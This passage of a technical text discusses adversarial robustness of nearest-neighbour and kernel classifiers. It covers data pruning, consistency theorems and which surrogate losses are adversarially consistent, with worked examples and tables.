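Pruning solves the $r$-optimal problem for the sample itself. That problem is to choose the best pair of regions more than $2r$ apart. If we replace the unknown distribution with the uniform distribution over the $n$ training examples, probability becomes a count, and the problem in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* is to choose subsets $S_+$ and $S_-$ of the training inputs that maximise

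$$\sum_{x_i\in S_+}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=+1\}+\sum_{x_i\in S_-}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=-1\}\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(S_+,S_-)>2r.$$

The correctly labelled points in the best pair of subsets are the pruned data. If $m$ points remain, the sample's ceiling is $m/n$.

On the strip data, pruning at $r=0.1$ keeps every negative point, because this leaves about 70% of the sample. Keeping a core of positive points and deleting the points within 0.2 of them on either side would leave about 54%. Any rule trained on the pruned data predicts −1 everywhere.

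Pruning also removes label noise. Where +1 has probability 0.8, about one training point in five is negative, and nearly all of these are within $2r$ of many positive points. Removing the negative points resolves these conflicts with the fewest deletions, so classifying by a single nearest neighbour can be enough after pruning.

### The consistency theorem

*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* proposed pruning and tested it, but did not prove that a rule trained on pruned data reaches the highest astuteness. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri supplied the proof. Their Algorithm 1 prunes the sample $S$ to its largest $r$-separated subset $S_r=\{(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_m,y_m)\}$ and trains a weight function on $S_r$. Theorem 18 states that the result is $r$-consistent on the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ if, for every $0<a<b$,

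$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{E}_S\left[\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\;\sup_{x:\,d(x,x_i)\le a}\;\sum_{j=1}^m w_j^{S_r}(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{d(x_j,x)>b\}\right]=0.$$

Theorem 12, for separated classes, has a similar condition but averages over fresh inputs, whereas Theorem 18 averages over the kept training points. A fresh input may fall in a region that pruning has emptied. The $r$-optimal classifier is not robust there either, so the rule need not behave well around that input. The kept points are separated even when the distribution is not, and they mark the region where the classifier should be astute.

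Pruning followed by a weight function is not strictly a weight function, because pruning uses the labels and the weights are not allowed to depend on them. The proof still holds, because it requires only that the weights be non-negative and sum to one.

The proof first shows that the classifier is astute on the kept points. For a slack $\gamma$, let $Z_i$ be the largest total weight that points farther than $r$ from the kept point $x_i$ receive anywhere in the ball of radius $r-\gamma$ around $x_i$. Kept points with opposite labels are more than $2r$ apart, so the classifier gives the right label throughout this ball if $Z_i\le 1/3$, as in the proof for separated classes.

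The theorem's condition implies that, for any $\varepsilon>0$, the average of the $Z_i$ is below $\varepsilon$ with high probability once the sample is large enough. Then at most $3\varepsilon m$ of the kept points have $Z_i>1/3$, so astuteness on the whole sample at radius $r-\gamma$ is at least $m/n-3\varepsilon$.

The $r$-optimal classifier has the highest astuteness on the distribution, $A_r^*(\mathcal{D})$. It does not depend on the sample, so by the law of large numbers its astuteness on a large sample is within $\varepsilon$ of $A_r^*(\mathcal{D})$. No classifier has astuteness above $m/n$ on the sample, so $m/n\ge A_r^*(\mathcal{D})-\varepsilon$. The learned classifier's astuteness on the sample is then at least $A_r^*(\mathcal{D})-4\varepsilon$.

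### From the sample to the distribution

We still need to show that the classifier is also astute on fresh data. The law of large numbers does not apply directly, because the classifier depends on the sample used to measure its astuteness. For example, if the labels are coin flips, the 1-nearest-neighbour rule has 100% accuracy on its training points and 50% on new ones.

Robustness with a positive radius rules out this kind of memorising. Lemma 25 of Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri again covers all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability with a finite number $s$ of balls of radius $\gamma<r/2$. The balls depend on the distribution but not on the sample. If the classifier is astute with radius $r$ at a positive training point in one of the balls, it also predicts +1 at every other point of that ball, and is robust there with radius $r-2\gamma$, because any two points of the ball are at most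 $2\gamma$ apart.

One astute training point thus settles the label of its whole ball, and no ball can contain astute points of both labels. The classifier may be very complicated, but for this purpose all that matters is which balls are positive, which are negative and which are neither. There are finitely many such patterns. For a large enough sample, the share of training examples that fit a pattern is close to its true probability for all patterns at once, including the one that the learned classifier happens to produce. Adding up the errors gives

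$$A_{r-2\gamma}(f,\mathcal{D})\;\ge\;A_r(f,\mathcal{D}_S)-4\varepsilon,$$

where $\mathcal{D}_S$ is the uniform distribution over the sample. The lemma starts from astuteness at radius $r$ and the first step delivers it at $r-\gamma$, but since $\gamma$ can be as small as we like, the theorem follows.

When the labels are coin flips, pruning at any fixed $r>0$ keeps only about half of a large enough sample. The sample astuteness is then about 1/2, which is also the best astuteness achievable on the underlying distribution.

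### Which rules the theorem covers

By Corollary 19, pruning followed by the $k_n$-nearest-neighbour rule is $r$-consistent for every $r>0$ if $k_n/n\to0$. The condition on the weights is easy to check for one neighbour. If $x$ lies within $a$ of a kept point, its nearest kept neighbour is also within $a$, so no weight falls beyond $b$.

With more neighbours, each ball needs at least $k_n$ kept points, and pruning might have left some balls with fewer. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri note that pruning always keeps at least half of the sample, since the larger of the two classes has no conflicts within itself. They ignore every ball that holds fewer than $\varepsilon m/s$ kept points. These balls contain at most $\varepsilon m$ kept points in total, and because $k_n/m\le 2k_n/n$ tends to zero, each remaining ball eventually contains more than $k_n$.

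Corollary 20 gives the same result for kernel classifiers, with the same requirements on the bandwidth and the kernel's decay as for separated data, so a Gaussian kernel also qualifies here.

In an earlier example, inputs were spread evenly over $[0,1]$, and the label was +1 with probability 0.8 on the left half and 0.2 on the right. The accuracy of the ordinary 1-nearest-neighbour rule tends to 68%, but its astuteness tends to zero at any positive radius. After the training data are pruned at $r=0.1$, the rule's astuteness at any radius just below 0.1 is at least 0.64 in the limit, the highest possible at radius 0.1.

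### Pruning does not mend a fragile rule

Pruning deletes nothing from data that are already $r$-separated, so it cannot help the histogram classifier on such data. On overlapping data, pruning creates more empty space, where the histogram predicts its default label.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested pruning on half-moons with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.08. They pruned at $r=0.1$ and measured astuteness at the slightly smaller radius 0.09. As the sample grew, the 1-nearest-neighbour rule's astuteness converged to about 0.8 and the histogram's to about 0.7.

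They did not compute the highest astuteness for this distribution, but the theorem bounds it. At radius 0.09, the limit for nearest neighbours can't exceed the optimum at 0.09, and by $r$-consistency it can't fall below the optimum at 0.1. If the curve had levelled off at 0.8, that value lies between the two optima, so the histogram is at least 0.1 below the optimum at radius 0.09.

Its 0.7 is still better than the 0.5 it reached without noise. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri do not explain the improvement. A likely reason is that noise gives the arcs some width, so positive inputs in the middle have mostly positive cells around them.

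Pruning can also help rules that the theorem doesn't cover. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* tested decision trees and random forests, which choose their splits using the labels. Pruning the training data at $r=0.3$ increased the average distance to the nearest adversarial example that the attack found on all nine data sets. At $r=0.1$ the benefit was less reliable, and for random forests the distance shrank slightly on four of the nine.

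### What pruning costs

Pruning takes the radius as an input, and the number of points it deletes depends heavily on that radius. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* reports results for the 1-nearest-neighbour rule, with features scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and distance measured by the largest change in any feature. It measures each accuracy on 200 test examples without an attack.

| Data set | Points before pruning | Points kept at $r=0.1$, 0.3, 0.5 | Accuracy before pruning | Accuracy at $r=0.1$, 0.3, 0.5 |
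|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 483 | 483, 473, 458 | 95% | 95%, 95%, 96.5% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 13,004, 11,128, 6,783 | 97.5% | 97.5%, 96.5%, 81% |
| Diabetes | 568 | 535, 379, 370 | 69.5% | 70%, 66%, 66% |
| Half-moons | 2,000 | 1,702, 1,144, 1,004 | 92% | 91.5%, 84%, 48% |

On the half-moons at $r=0.5$, pruning keeps barely half the points, the minimum possible with two classes. It has in effect kept one class, and the accuracy of 48% is what a constant classifier would get. Pruning is still working as intended, because a constant classifier may well be the most astute one at such a large radius, but that classifier is not useful when accuracy also matters.

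On Diabetes, pruning at $r=0.5$ makes the average distance to the nearest adversarial example almost 11 times as large. But most of this gain probably comes from rarely or never predicting one of the classes, since the 3-nearest-neighbour rule trained on the same pruned data predicts a single label everywhere and has the same accuracy of 66%.

The kept share $m/n$ can be computed before any training, and no classifier can have a higher astuteness on the sample. On the half-moons it falls from 85% at $r=0.1$ to 57% at $r=0.3$. Pruning must be repeated for each radius, and the guarantee holds only against attackers whose radius is just below the chosen one. A classifier trained for $r=0.3$ is at least as astute against an attacker with radius 0.1 as against one with radius 0.3, but it may be far from the best at 0.1, because pruning has removed points that a classifier could have protected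 at that radius.

Some of the deleted points have the more likely label but are close to the other class. Deleting them can move the decision boundary away from the Bayes classifier's. On the strip data, accuracy falls from the Bayes classifier's 90% to 70%.

### More than two classes

With three or more labels, finding the largest separated subset is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every data set. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* mentions a greedy method that deletes at most twice as many points as necessary. One such method repeatedly picks two conflicting points and deletes both. Any solution must delete at least one point from each pair, which gives the factor of two.

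The classes in the greedy subset are still more than $2r$ apart, so a nearest-neighbour rule is robust at every point kept. The guarantee relative to $A_r^*$ is weaker, because the proof of Theorem 18 relies on the subset being the largest. If the best classifier has an astuteness of 0.9, the exact method deletes about 10% of a large sample and the greedy one up to 20%. The same proof then guarantees an astuteness of only about 0.8 for the greedy method, or $2A_r^*-1$ in general, which is trivial when $A_r^*$ is 1/2 or less.

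### How large a sample

Theorem 18 says that some sample size is large enough, but not which. For the pruned 1-nearest-neighbour rule, we can get a bound from the proof. Suppose inputs lie in the unit square, with distance measured by the larger change in the two coordinates, and $r$ is at least 0.1. Divide the square into 100 cells of side 0.1. The rule is robust with radius $r$ at every kept point, so each cell with a kept point has one settled label. There are at most $3^{100}$ patterns of positive, negative and unsettled cells. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average strays from its mean, then shows that with $n$ examples and 95% confidence,

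$$A_{r-0.1}(f,\mathcal{D})\;\ge\;A_r^*(\mathcal{D})-\sqrt{\frac{100\ln 3+\ln 40}{2n}}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}.$$

For $n=22{,}700$ the loss is about 0.06 for any distribution on the square. Ordinary accuracy has no such bound, because learning can be arbitrarily slow on some distributions. The difference comes from the slack in the radius, which means the classifier never has to resolve detail finer than a cell.

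But the slack of 0.1 is large, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension. Halving the slack in the square takes 400 cells and about four times as much data. The digit images had 25 features after compression, so dividing their space into cells of side 0.1 gives $10^{25}$ cells. The bound is useless there unless the data occupy a tiny part of the space.

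## Letting the robust region vary from point to point

Pruning works for one radius at a time. In 2021 Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri showed that some learning rules approach the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier without fixing a radius in advance or deleting points. Because the noisy labels remain, these rules need enough neighbours to outvote them, which is more than ordinary consistency requires.

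### One guarantee for near and distant classes

Neighbourhood consistency measures astuteness over the regions $V_x^\kappa$, whose points are closer to $x$ than to any opposing input by the factor $\kappa$. Formally, a learning rule is neighbourhood-consistent if, for any distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and any $\varepsilon,\delta,\kappa$ between 0 and 1, there is a sample size beyond which, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

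$$A_{V^\kappa}(f_n,\mathcal{D})\;\ge\;A(g,\mathcal{D})-\varepsilon.$$

Here $f_n$ is the learned classifier and $g$ the Bayes classifier.

If the nearest opposing input is at distance $D$ from $x$, then $V_x^\kappa$ contains the ball around $x$ of radius $\kappa D/(1+\kappa)$, which is $0.47D$ for $\kappa=0.9$. On an $r$-separated distribution, $D > 2r$, so this radius exceeds $2\kappa r/(1+\kappa)$, which approaches $r$ as $\kappa$ approaches 1. A neighbourhood-consistent rule is therefore also $r$-consistent on every $r$-separated distribution, without needing $r$ as an input.

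### How many neighbours the rule needs

For the $k$-nearest-neighbour rule to be neighbourhood-consistent, $k$ must grow faster than $\log n$ while $k/n$ shrinks to zero. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that these conditions are sufficient (Corollary 12) and that the rule fails if $k$ never exceeds some fixed multiple of $\log n$ (Theorem 8). Their example for the failure has inputs uniform on $[0,1]$ and $\eta(x)=x$, so the Bayes classifier switches labels at $x=1/2$ and is right 75% of the time.

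Accuracy is an average over inputs, so it falls only slightly when the neighbours' majority vote is wrong in a few places. Astuteness over a region can fall much more, because a single point with the wrong label counts as an error for every input whose region contains that point.

Suppose there are 1,000,000 training points. About 100,000 of them lie between 0.7 and 0.8, where $\eta$ is about 0.75, and we can cut these into consecutive blocks of $k$. Each block has a point near its middle whose $k$ nearest neighbours are exactly that block. If most labels in the block are −1, the classifier wrongly predicts −1 at that point. The table gives the number of such blocks in this stretch and, for comparison, in the stretch from 0.55 to 0.65. All figures are approximate, and we treat $\eta$ as constant within each stretch.

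| $k$ | $\eta$ | Blocks | Chance that a block votes wrongly | Expected wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.75 | 14,000 | 7% | 1,000 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 14,000 | 29% | 4,100 |
| 101 | 0.75 | 990 | at most 0.0003% | at most 0.003 |
| 101 | 0.6 | 990 | 2% | 21 |

The bound for $k=101$ at $\eta=0.75$ is Hoeffding's, and the other chances are binomial probabilities.

Separate blocks are enough to show that $k=7$ fails, but showing that $k=101$ succeeds requires considering all of the roughly 100,000 overlapping runs of 101 consecutive training points, since any of them can be the neighbours of a point. Hoeffding's bound is loose here, but the binomial probability of a wrong vote is only about $3\times10^{-8}$, so we expect about 0.003 wrong votes among all these runs. Letting $\eta$ vary over its real range, down to 0.7, raises the expected number to about 0.1.

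At $\kappa=0.5$, the region of the input 0.75 runs from 0.667 to 1. One wrong answer at 0.75 means the rule is not astute at any input between 0.625 and 0.875, a quarter of the data. With $k=7$, wrong answers are so common that practically every input has one in its region. The rule's accuracy is about 72%, close to the best possible, but its astuteness over the regions is about zero.

With $k=101$ the wrong answers have disappeared from the outer parts of the interval but persist up to about $\eta=0.67$. They stop inputs up to about 0.75, and by symmetry down to about 0.25, from counting towards astuteness, which is therefore roughly 0.4. Neighbourhood consistency requires astuteness to converge to 0.75.

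The proof of Theorem 8 shows that no fixed multiple of $\log n$ closes this gap. At a given $\eta$, the chance that a block votes wrongly is at least about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2k}}\,e^{-kD},\qquad D=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1}{4\eta(1-\eta)}.$$

If $k=C\ln n$, the exponential factor is $n^{-CD}$. The number of blocks is proportional to $n/k$, so the expected number of wrong blocks grows without limit wherever $CD<1$. This happens for $\eta$ from 0.5 to about 0.79 when $C=5$, to about 0.60 when $C=50$, and to about 0.53 when $C=500$. This range of $\eta$ narrows as $C$ increases, but for any fixed $C$ it contains a fixed share of the data, however large $n$ is.

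When $k$ grows faster than $\log n$, the band shrinks to nothing. Where every nearby input has $\eta\ge 1/2+\Delta$, a set of $k$ neighbours votes wrongly with probability at most $e^{-2k\Delta^2}$. In $d$ dimensions with Euclidean distance, the number of different neighbour sets is at most of order $n^{d+2}$, so the expected number of wrong ones is at most of order

$$n^{d+2}\,e^{-2k\Delta^2}.$$

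This tends to zero for every $\Delta>0$ once $k$ outgrows $\log n$.

Statisticians found the same threshold long before research on adversarial examples began. Devroye and Wagner (1977), in *The Strong Uniform Consistency of Nearest Neighbor Density Estimates*, estimated a probability density from the distance to the $k$-th nearest sample point. They proved that, for a uniformly continuous density, the largest error anywhere in the space tends to zero if $k/n\to0$ and $k/\log n\to\infty$. Devroye (1978), in *The Uniform Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Regression Function Estimators*, proved uniform convergence for nearest-neighbour estimates of a numerical response. *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* (2017) points out that uniform guarantees are stronger than guarantees on the error averaged over inputs. Robustness requires the stronger kind because an attacker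 can choose a point within the region.

### The gap that Wang and colleagues left

Wang and colleagues had shown that a fixed $k$ fails to match the Bayes classifier's robustness and that $k$ of order $\sqrt{dn\log n}$ is enough, but they did not settle what happens in between. For a million points on a line ($d = 1$), $\sqrt{dn\log n}$ is about 3,700 neighbours, while $\log n$ is about 14.

Theorem 8 extends the failure from fixed $k$ to any $k$ of order $\log n$. The counting argument above also covers their target, since it shows that the vote is right at every point well inside a region where one label is likelier, and a ball of radius $r$ can replace $V_x^\kappa$. So any $k$ that grows faster than $\log n$ works as long as $k/n$ shrinks to zero, and the rule does not need $\sqrt{dn\log n}$ neighbours.

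The larger figure seems to come from a lost square root. The proof by Wang and colleagues requires the margin $\Delta k/n$ to exceed the sampling errors, which are of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{d\log n}{n}}+\frac{d\log n}{n}.$$

This is a quadratic inequality in $\sqrt{k/n}$, and it holds once $k$ exceeds a multiple of $d\log n/\Delta^2$. The published theorem applies the resulting lower bound to $k/n$ instead of $\sqrt{k/n}$. This is sufficient because $k/n \le \sqrt{k/n}$, but it requires far more neighbours than the argument needs.

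### Conditions for other weight functions

Counting neighbour sets is enough for nearest neighbours because they all have the same weight, but a kernel gives every training point a different weight. Theorem 11 of Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri covers both cases using two quantities.

The *probability radius* $r_p(x)$ is the smallest radius at which the ball around $x$ contains at least a share $p$ of the data distribution. For inputs spread evenly over $[0,1]$ and $p=0.1$, it is 0.05 at $x=0.5$, 0.1 at $x=0$, and 0.6 at $x=1.5$. Nearness here depends on the share of the distribution in the ball, so even a point far from all the data has neighbours that count as near.

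The *splitting number* $T$ of a rule is the number of different groups of training points it can single out. Each group consists of the training points that lie within some distance of a point $x$ and have at least some minimum weight there, where $x$, the distance and the minimum weight can take any value. For a decreasing kernel on a line, each group is a run of consecutive training points, so a million points give at most about $5\times10^{11}$ groups. This is far fewer than the $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible subsets, and its natural logarithm is about 27.

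A weight function is neighbourhood-consistent on a distribution if there is a sequence of whole numbers $t_n$ for which four conditions hold:

1. The rule is consistent on the distribution.
2. For every $p$ between 0 and 1, $\;\mathbb{E}\sup_x\sum_i w_i(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{d(x,x_i)>r_p(x)\}\to0$.
3. $\mathbb{E}\big[t_n\sup_{x}\max_i w_i(x)\big]\to0$.
4. $\mathbb{E}\big[\log T/t_n\big]\to0$.

Conditions 2 and 3 strengthen two conditions of Stone's theorem by requiring them to hold even at the worst point of the space, not just at a typical input. The theorem for separated classes fixed the distance beyond which weight must vanish. Here that distance can vary from point to point, so the rule can adapt to classes that are close in one place and far apart in another. Condition 4 has no counterpart in Stone's theorem.

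The proof starts with an input $x$ with $\eta(x)>1/2$. Because $\kappa<1$, there is some $\gamma>0$ such that every point $x'$ of its region is at least $\gamma$ closer to $x$ than to any opposing input. Take the ball around $x'$ whose radius is $\gamma/2$ more than the distance from $x'$ to $x$. It contains the ball of radius $\gamma/2$ around $x$, which has some probability $p>0$, and it stays at least $\gamma/2$ away from the opposing inputs. So all the data within $r_p(x')$ of $x'$ have $\eta$ above $1/2+\Delta$ for some $\Delta>0$.

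The next step is to show that the noise in this ball's labels averages out. With labels coded as ±1, a group of more than $t_n$ training points that all have $\eta>1/2+\Delta$ has an expected average label above $2\Delta$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the actual average is below $\Delta$ with probability at most $e^{-t_n\Delta^2/2}$. There are at most $T$ groups, so by condition 4 the probability that any group's average falls below $\Delta$ tends to zero.

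We now add up the vote at $x'$. Training points beyond $r_p(x')$ have less than $\Delta/5$ of the weight, by condition 2. The $t_n$ heaviest points, whose labels may be unfavorable by chance, together have less than $\Delta/5$, by condition 3. The rest of the vote is a weighted sum over groups larger than $t_n$, each with an average label of at least $\Delta$, and it contributes at least $4\Delta/5$. The first two parts can subtract less than $2\Delta/5$, so the total is at least $2\Delta/5$ and the rule outputs +1.

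For nearest neighbours, $t_n$ must be large compared with $\log n$ and small compared with $k$. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri take $t_n=\sqrt{dk\log n}$, which satisfies both requirements exactly when $k$ grows faster than $\log n$.

The proof covers fewer cases than the statement. It assumes that $\eta$ is continuous on the set of possible inputs, although the definition of neighbourhood consistency allows any distribution. It also uses a bound on the number of groups that balls can pick out. This bound holds for Euclidean distance, but the paper allows any metric, and balls in some metrics can pick out far more groups.

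### Bandwidths that shrink slowly

Corollary 13 gives sufficient conditions for a kernel classifier:

- $K$ is decreasing and has a finite integral over the space;
- $h_n\to0$ and $nh_n^d\to\infty$;
- $K(cu)/K(u)\to0$ as $u$ grows, for every $c>1$;
- $\dfrac{n}{\log n}\,K(u/h_n)\to\infty$ for every $u\ge0$.

The first two conditions give ordinary consistency, and the third is the decay condition from the separated case. The last is new and limits how fast the bandwidth may shrink.

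A narrow bandwidth is harmful at points away from the data. Suppose the nearest training point is at distance 0.5 and the second nearest at 0.51. With a Gaussian kernel and a bandwidth of 0.05, the second has only 2% of the weight of the first. The rule then behaves much like a 1-nearest-neighbour rule and is similarly sensitive to noisy labels. After pruning, few noisy labels remain, so a narrow bandwidth does no harm, and the corresponding result for pruned data has no such condition.

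For a Gaussian kernel, the last condition requires the bandwidth to shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt{\log n}$. That quantity falls by only 29% as the sample grows from a thousand to a million. A bandwidth that satisfies the condition is thus nearly constant over any realistic range of sample sizes, and the theorem is of little use in choosing its value.

Histograms fail here too because of their empty cells, however many points the occupied cells hold. In the earlier interval example, the boundary settles at 0.25, the edge of the positive class, and the negative inputs begin at 0.5. The region of a positive input $x$ crosses that boundary if $x>(1-\kappa)/4$. If altered inputs must stay between 0 and 1, the astuteness over the regions tends to $1-\kappa/2$, whereas neighbourhood consistency requires a limit of 1. The limit is 0.95 at $\kappa=0.1$ and 0.75 at $\kappa=0.5$.

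### Two kernels on overlaid circles

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested two kernel classifiers on data in the plane. With probability 0.7 an input lies on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, where the usual label is +1. Otherwise it lies on a circle of radius 0.2 around the point $(0.5,\,0)$, where the usual label is −1. The small circle is inside the large one and off centre, so the gap between the classes varies from 0.3 on one side to 1.3 on the other. Each label is flipped with probability 0.2, so the best possible accuracy is 0.8.

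The exponential kernel $K(u)=e^{-u}$, with bandwidth $1/(10\sqrt{\log n})$, satisfies the conditions of Corollary 13, but the polynomial kernel $K(u)=1/(1+u^2)$, with bandwidth $1/(10n^{1/3})$, violates the decay condition. The experiment measured astuteness over $V_x^\kappa$ for $\kappa=0.1$, 0.3 and 0.5 by checking the prediction on a grid of points 0.01 apart. Between grid points, it relied on a bound on how fast the vote can change.

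With the exponential kernel, astuteness approached 0.8 for all three values of $\kappa$, but more slowly for larger $\kappa$. With the polynomial kernel, accuracy appeared to converge but astuteness did not, and astuteness was lower for larger $\kappa$. Each measurement averages three trials of 20 test points, so its standard error is about 5 percentage points near 0.8. The experiment can therefore show the broad pattern but not small differences.

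Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri attribute the polynomial kernel's failure to the conditions it violates, but slow decay does not explain a failure at $\kappa\le0.5$ on these data. As the bandwidth shrinks, a training point's weight at a location off the data becomes proportional to one over the squared distance between them. The average of this quantity over a circle has a simple formula, which puts the limiting boundary on a circle of radius 0.52 around $(0.35,\,0)$, between the two data circles. Every region stays on the correct side of that boundary for $\kappa$ up to about 0.57, so with enough data the polynomial kernel should reach 0.8 at all three tested values and fail only at larger ones.

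The bandwidth is a more likely cause. With 1,000 training points, the points on the large circle are about 0.009 apart. The polynomial kernel's bandwidth is 0.01, so only a few noisy labels determine each vote near the circle. The exponential kernel's bandwidth is about four times as wide, at 0.038. With a larger $\kappa$, each region contains a longer arc of the circle, so there are more places where the vote can be wrong.

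## Choosing a training loss, and why convex losses can fail

Nearest-neighbour and kernel rules store the training data and classify by a vote. Most classifiers in use, including neural networks, are instead trained by adjusting their parameters step by step to reduce a penalty on the training data. It is hard to directly minimise the number of examples on which the classifier is wrong or fragile. A tiny change in the parameters usually leaves that number the same, so its gradient doesn't show how to reduce it. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) point out in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* that minimising it is also NP-hard for most families of classifiers. Training therefore minimises a surrogate loss, which is useful only if a low surrogate loss leads to a low adversarial risk.

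### The surrogate risk under attack

Let $f$ now be a score function, which assigns each point a real number. The classifier predicts +1 where $f(x)>0$ and −1 elsewhere. The margin of an example $(x,y)$ is $y f(x)$, so a positive margin means the prediction is correct, and a large one means the score is also far from the threshold 0. A surrogate loss $\phi$ assigns each margin a penalty that never increases as the margin grows. Two common choices are the hinge loss, $\max(1-a,0)$ at margin $a$, and the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-a})$. Both are convex, meaning that a line segment joining any two points on the graph never passes below the graph.

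With an attacker, each example contributes its worst penalty within the ball:

$$R_{\phi,r}(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{x':\,d(x,x')\le r}\phi\big(y f(x')\big)\Big].$$

This is the adversarial surrogate risk. Adversarial training minimises it on the training data, with an attack algorithm standing in for the supremum.

The hinge loss is at least 1 whenever the margin is zero or negative, so the adversarial risk never exceeds the adversarial hinge risk. If training brings the adversarial hinge risk down to 0.05, an attacker can succeed on at most 5% of examples. But on noisy data, the lowest adversarial hinge risk may be close to 1, which makes the bound useless.

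Call a sequence of score functions minimising if its surrogate risk tends to the infimum over all score functions. The loss $\phi$ is adversarially consistent for a distribution if, along every minimising sequence, the adversarial risk also tends to its infimum, $1-A_r^*$. This is a property of the loss rather than of a learning rule, and its definition involves no sample.

### One input at a time, or all together

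Without an attacker, the analysis can proceed input by input. If an input has label probability $\eta$ and score $a$, its expected penalty is

$$C_\phi(\eta,a)=\eta\,\phi(a)+(1-\eta)\,\phi(-a).$$

A loss is calibrated if, for every $\eta$, bringing this penalty close enough to its minimum also brings the error rate at the input close to its minimum. For the hinge loss at $\eta=0.8$, the minimum penalty is 0.4, at a score of 1, while any score of 0 or less has a penalty of at least 1. Any score with a penalty below 1 is therefore positive, which is the correct sign.

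Calibration concerns a single input and consistency concerns a whole distribution, but the two are equivalent without an attacker. This is because the surrogate risk is the average of $C_\phi(\eta(x),f(x))$, and we can change $f$ at one input without affecting the penalty at any other. A convex loss has both properties exactly when it has a negative slope at 0, as the hinge and logistic losses do.

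With an attacker, the penalty at $x$ depends on the scores throughout the ball around $x$. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) shows that the lowest penalty for a single input is the same as without an attacker, because a constant score over the ball achieves it. But the balls around different inputs overlap, so a single score can affect the penalties of many inputs.

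Suppose the inputs 0 and 1 are equally likely, with labels −1 and +1, and $r=0.6$. A score of −1 throughout the ball around 0 gives the first input zero adversarial hinge loss, and a score of +1 throughout the ball around 1 does the same for the second. No score function can do both, because the balls share the points from 0.4 to 0.6. If the score at one of these points is $s$, the attacker can move either input there, so the adversarial hinge loss is at least $1+s$ on the negative input and at least $1-s$ on the positive one. These bounds average to 1, so the lowest adversarial hinge risk is 1, although the average of the two separate minima is 0.

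Neither label is noisy here, but the shared points behave like an input that is equally likely to have either label. Calibration under attack covers only distributions with a single possible input. It is therefore necessary for consistency on all distributions, but proving that it is sufficient requires a separate argument.

### A minimising sequence that fails

In the version of Meunier and colleagues' counterexample given in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, the two classes are equally likely and their inputs are uniformly distributed over the same ball of radius $r$. The label is therefore a fair coin flip at every input, so no classifier has an error rate below 1/2, even without an attacker. A constant classifier has an adversarial risk of exactly 1/2, which is therefore the optimum.

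Now let $f_n$ be $1/n$ everywhere except at the centre of the ball, where it is $-1/n$.

- Every input is within $r$ of the centre, so the attacker can move any positive example there, where the answer is −1.
- The attacker can keep any negative example away from the centre, where the answer is +1.

The adversarial risk of every $f_n$ is therefore 1, the worst possible. The surrogate risk is $\phi(-1/n)$, because the lowest margin within reach is $-1/n$ for both labels, and this tends to $\phi(0)$. For a convex loss, $\phi(0)$ is the minimum, since convexity gives

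$$\tfrac12\phi(a)+\tfrac12\phi(-a)\;\ge\;\phi(0)\quad\text{for every } a.$$

At $n=100$, the hinge risk is 1.01 (its minimum is 1) and the logistic risk is 0.698 (its minimum is 0.693), so training looks almost finished even though the attacker succeeds on every example.

The failure doesn't depend on $f_n$ jumping at a single point, which no ordinary neural network would do. The linear score $x_1/n$, where $x_1$ is the first coordinate measured from the centre, fails in the same way. An attacker can push almost any input in the ball to either side of the boundary $x_1=0$, so the adversarial risk is again 1. No margin is below $-2r/n$, so the surrogate risk again tends to $\phi(0)$.

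For the hinge and logistic losses, every score function that attains the minimum exactly is constant wherever an attacker can reach, and has the optimal adversarial risk of 1/2. But functions that come arbitrarily close to the minimum can have the worst possible adversarial risk. Checking exact minimisers is therefore not enough to establish consistency when there is an attacker, although it is enough without one if we allow infinite scores.

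Training with a convex loss need not end this badly, despite the counterexample. Consistency requires every minimising sequence to succeed, but an algorithm produces only one, which might be the harmless constants $1/n$. However, the surrogate risk approaches its minimum either way, so we cannot tell from its value whether the sequence is harmful.

### Which losses pass

Frank and Niles-Weed, in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, prove that this kind of failure is the only obstacle. They assume that $\phi$ is continuous, non-negative and non-increasing, and tends to 0 for large margins. Such a loss is adversarially consistent for all distributions if and only if

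$$\inf_a\;\tfrac12\big(\phi(a)+\phi(-a)\big)\;<\;\phi(0).$$

The left side is the lowest expected penalty at an input where both labels are equally likely, and the right side is the penalty for a score of 0 there. The loss must make committing to either label strictly better than giving a score of 0, and by the inequality above, no convex loss does.

| Loss | $\phi(a)$ | $\phi(0)$ | Infimum of the average | Adversarially consistent |
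|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $\max(1-a,0)$ | 1 | 1 | no |
| Logistic | $\ln(1+e^{-a})$ | 0.693 | 0.693 | no |
| Sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{a})$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| $\rho$-margin, $\rho>0$ | $\min(1,\max(1-a/\rho,0))$ | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| Shifted sigmoid, shift 1 | $1/(1+e^{a-1})$ | 0.731 | 0.5 | yes |

The $\rho$-margin loss is 1 for every negative margin, falls linearly to 0 at margin $\rho$, and is 0 for all larger margins. A function equal to $\rho$ everywhere has loss 0 on one label and 1 on the other, an average of 1/2. In the ball example, $f_n$ has a $\rho$-margin risk of 1 for every $n$, so it is no longer a minimising sequence.

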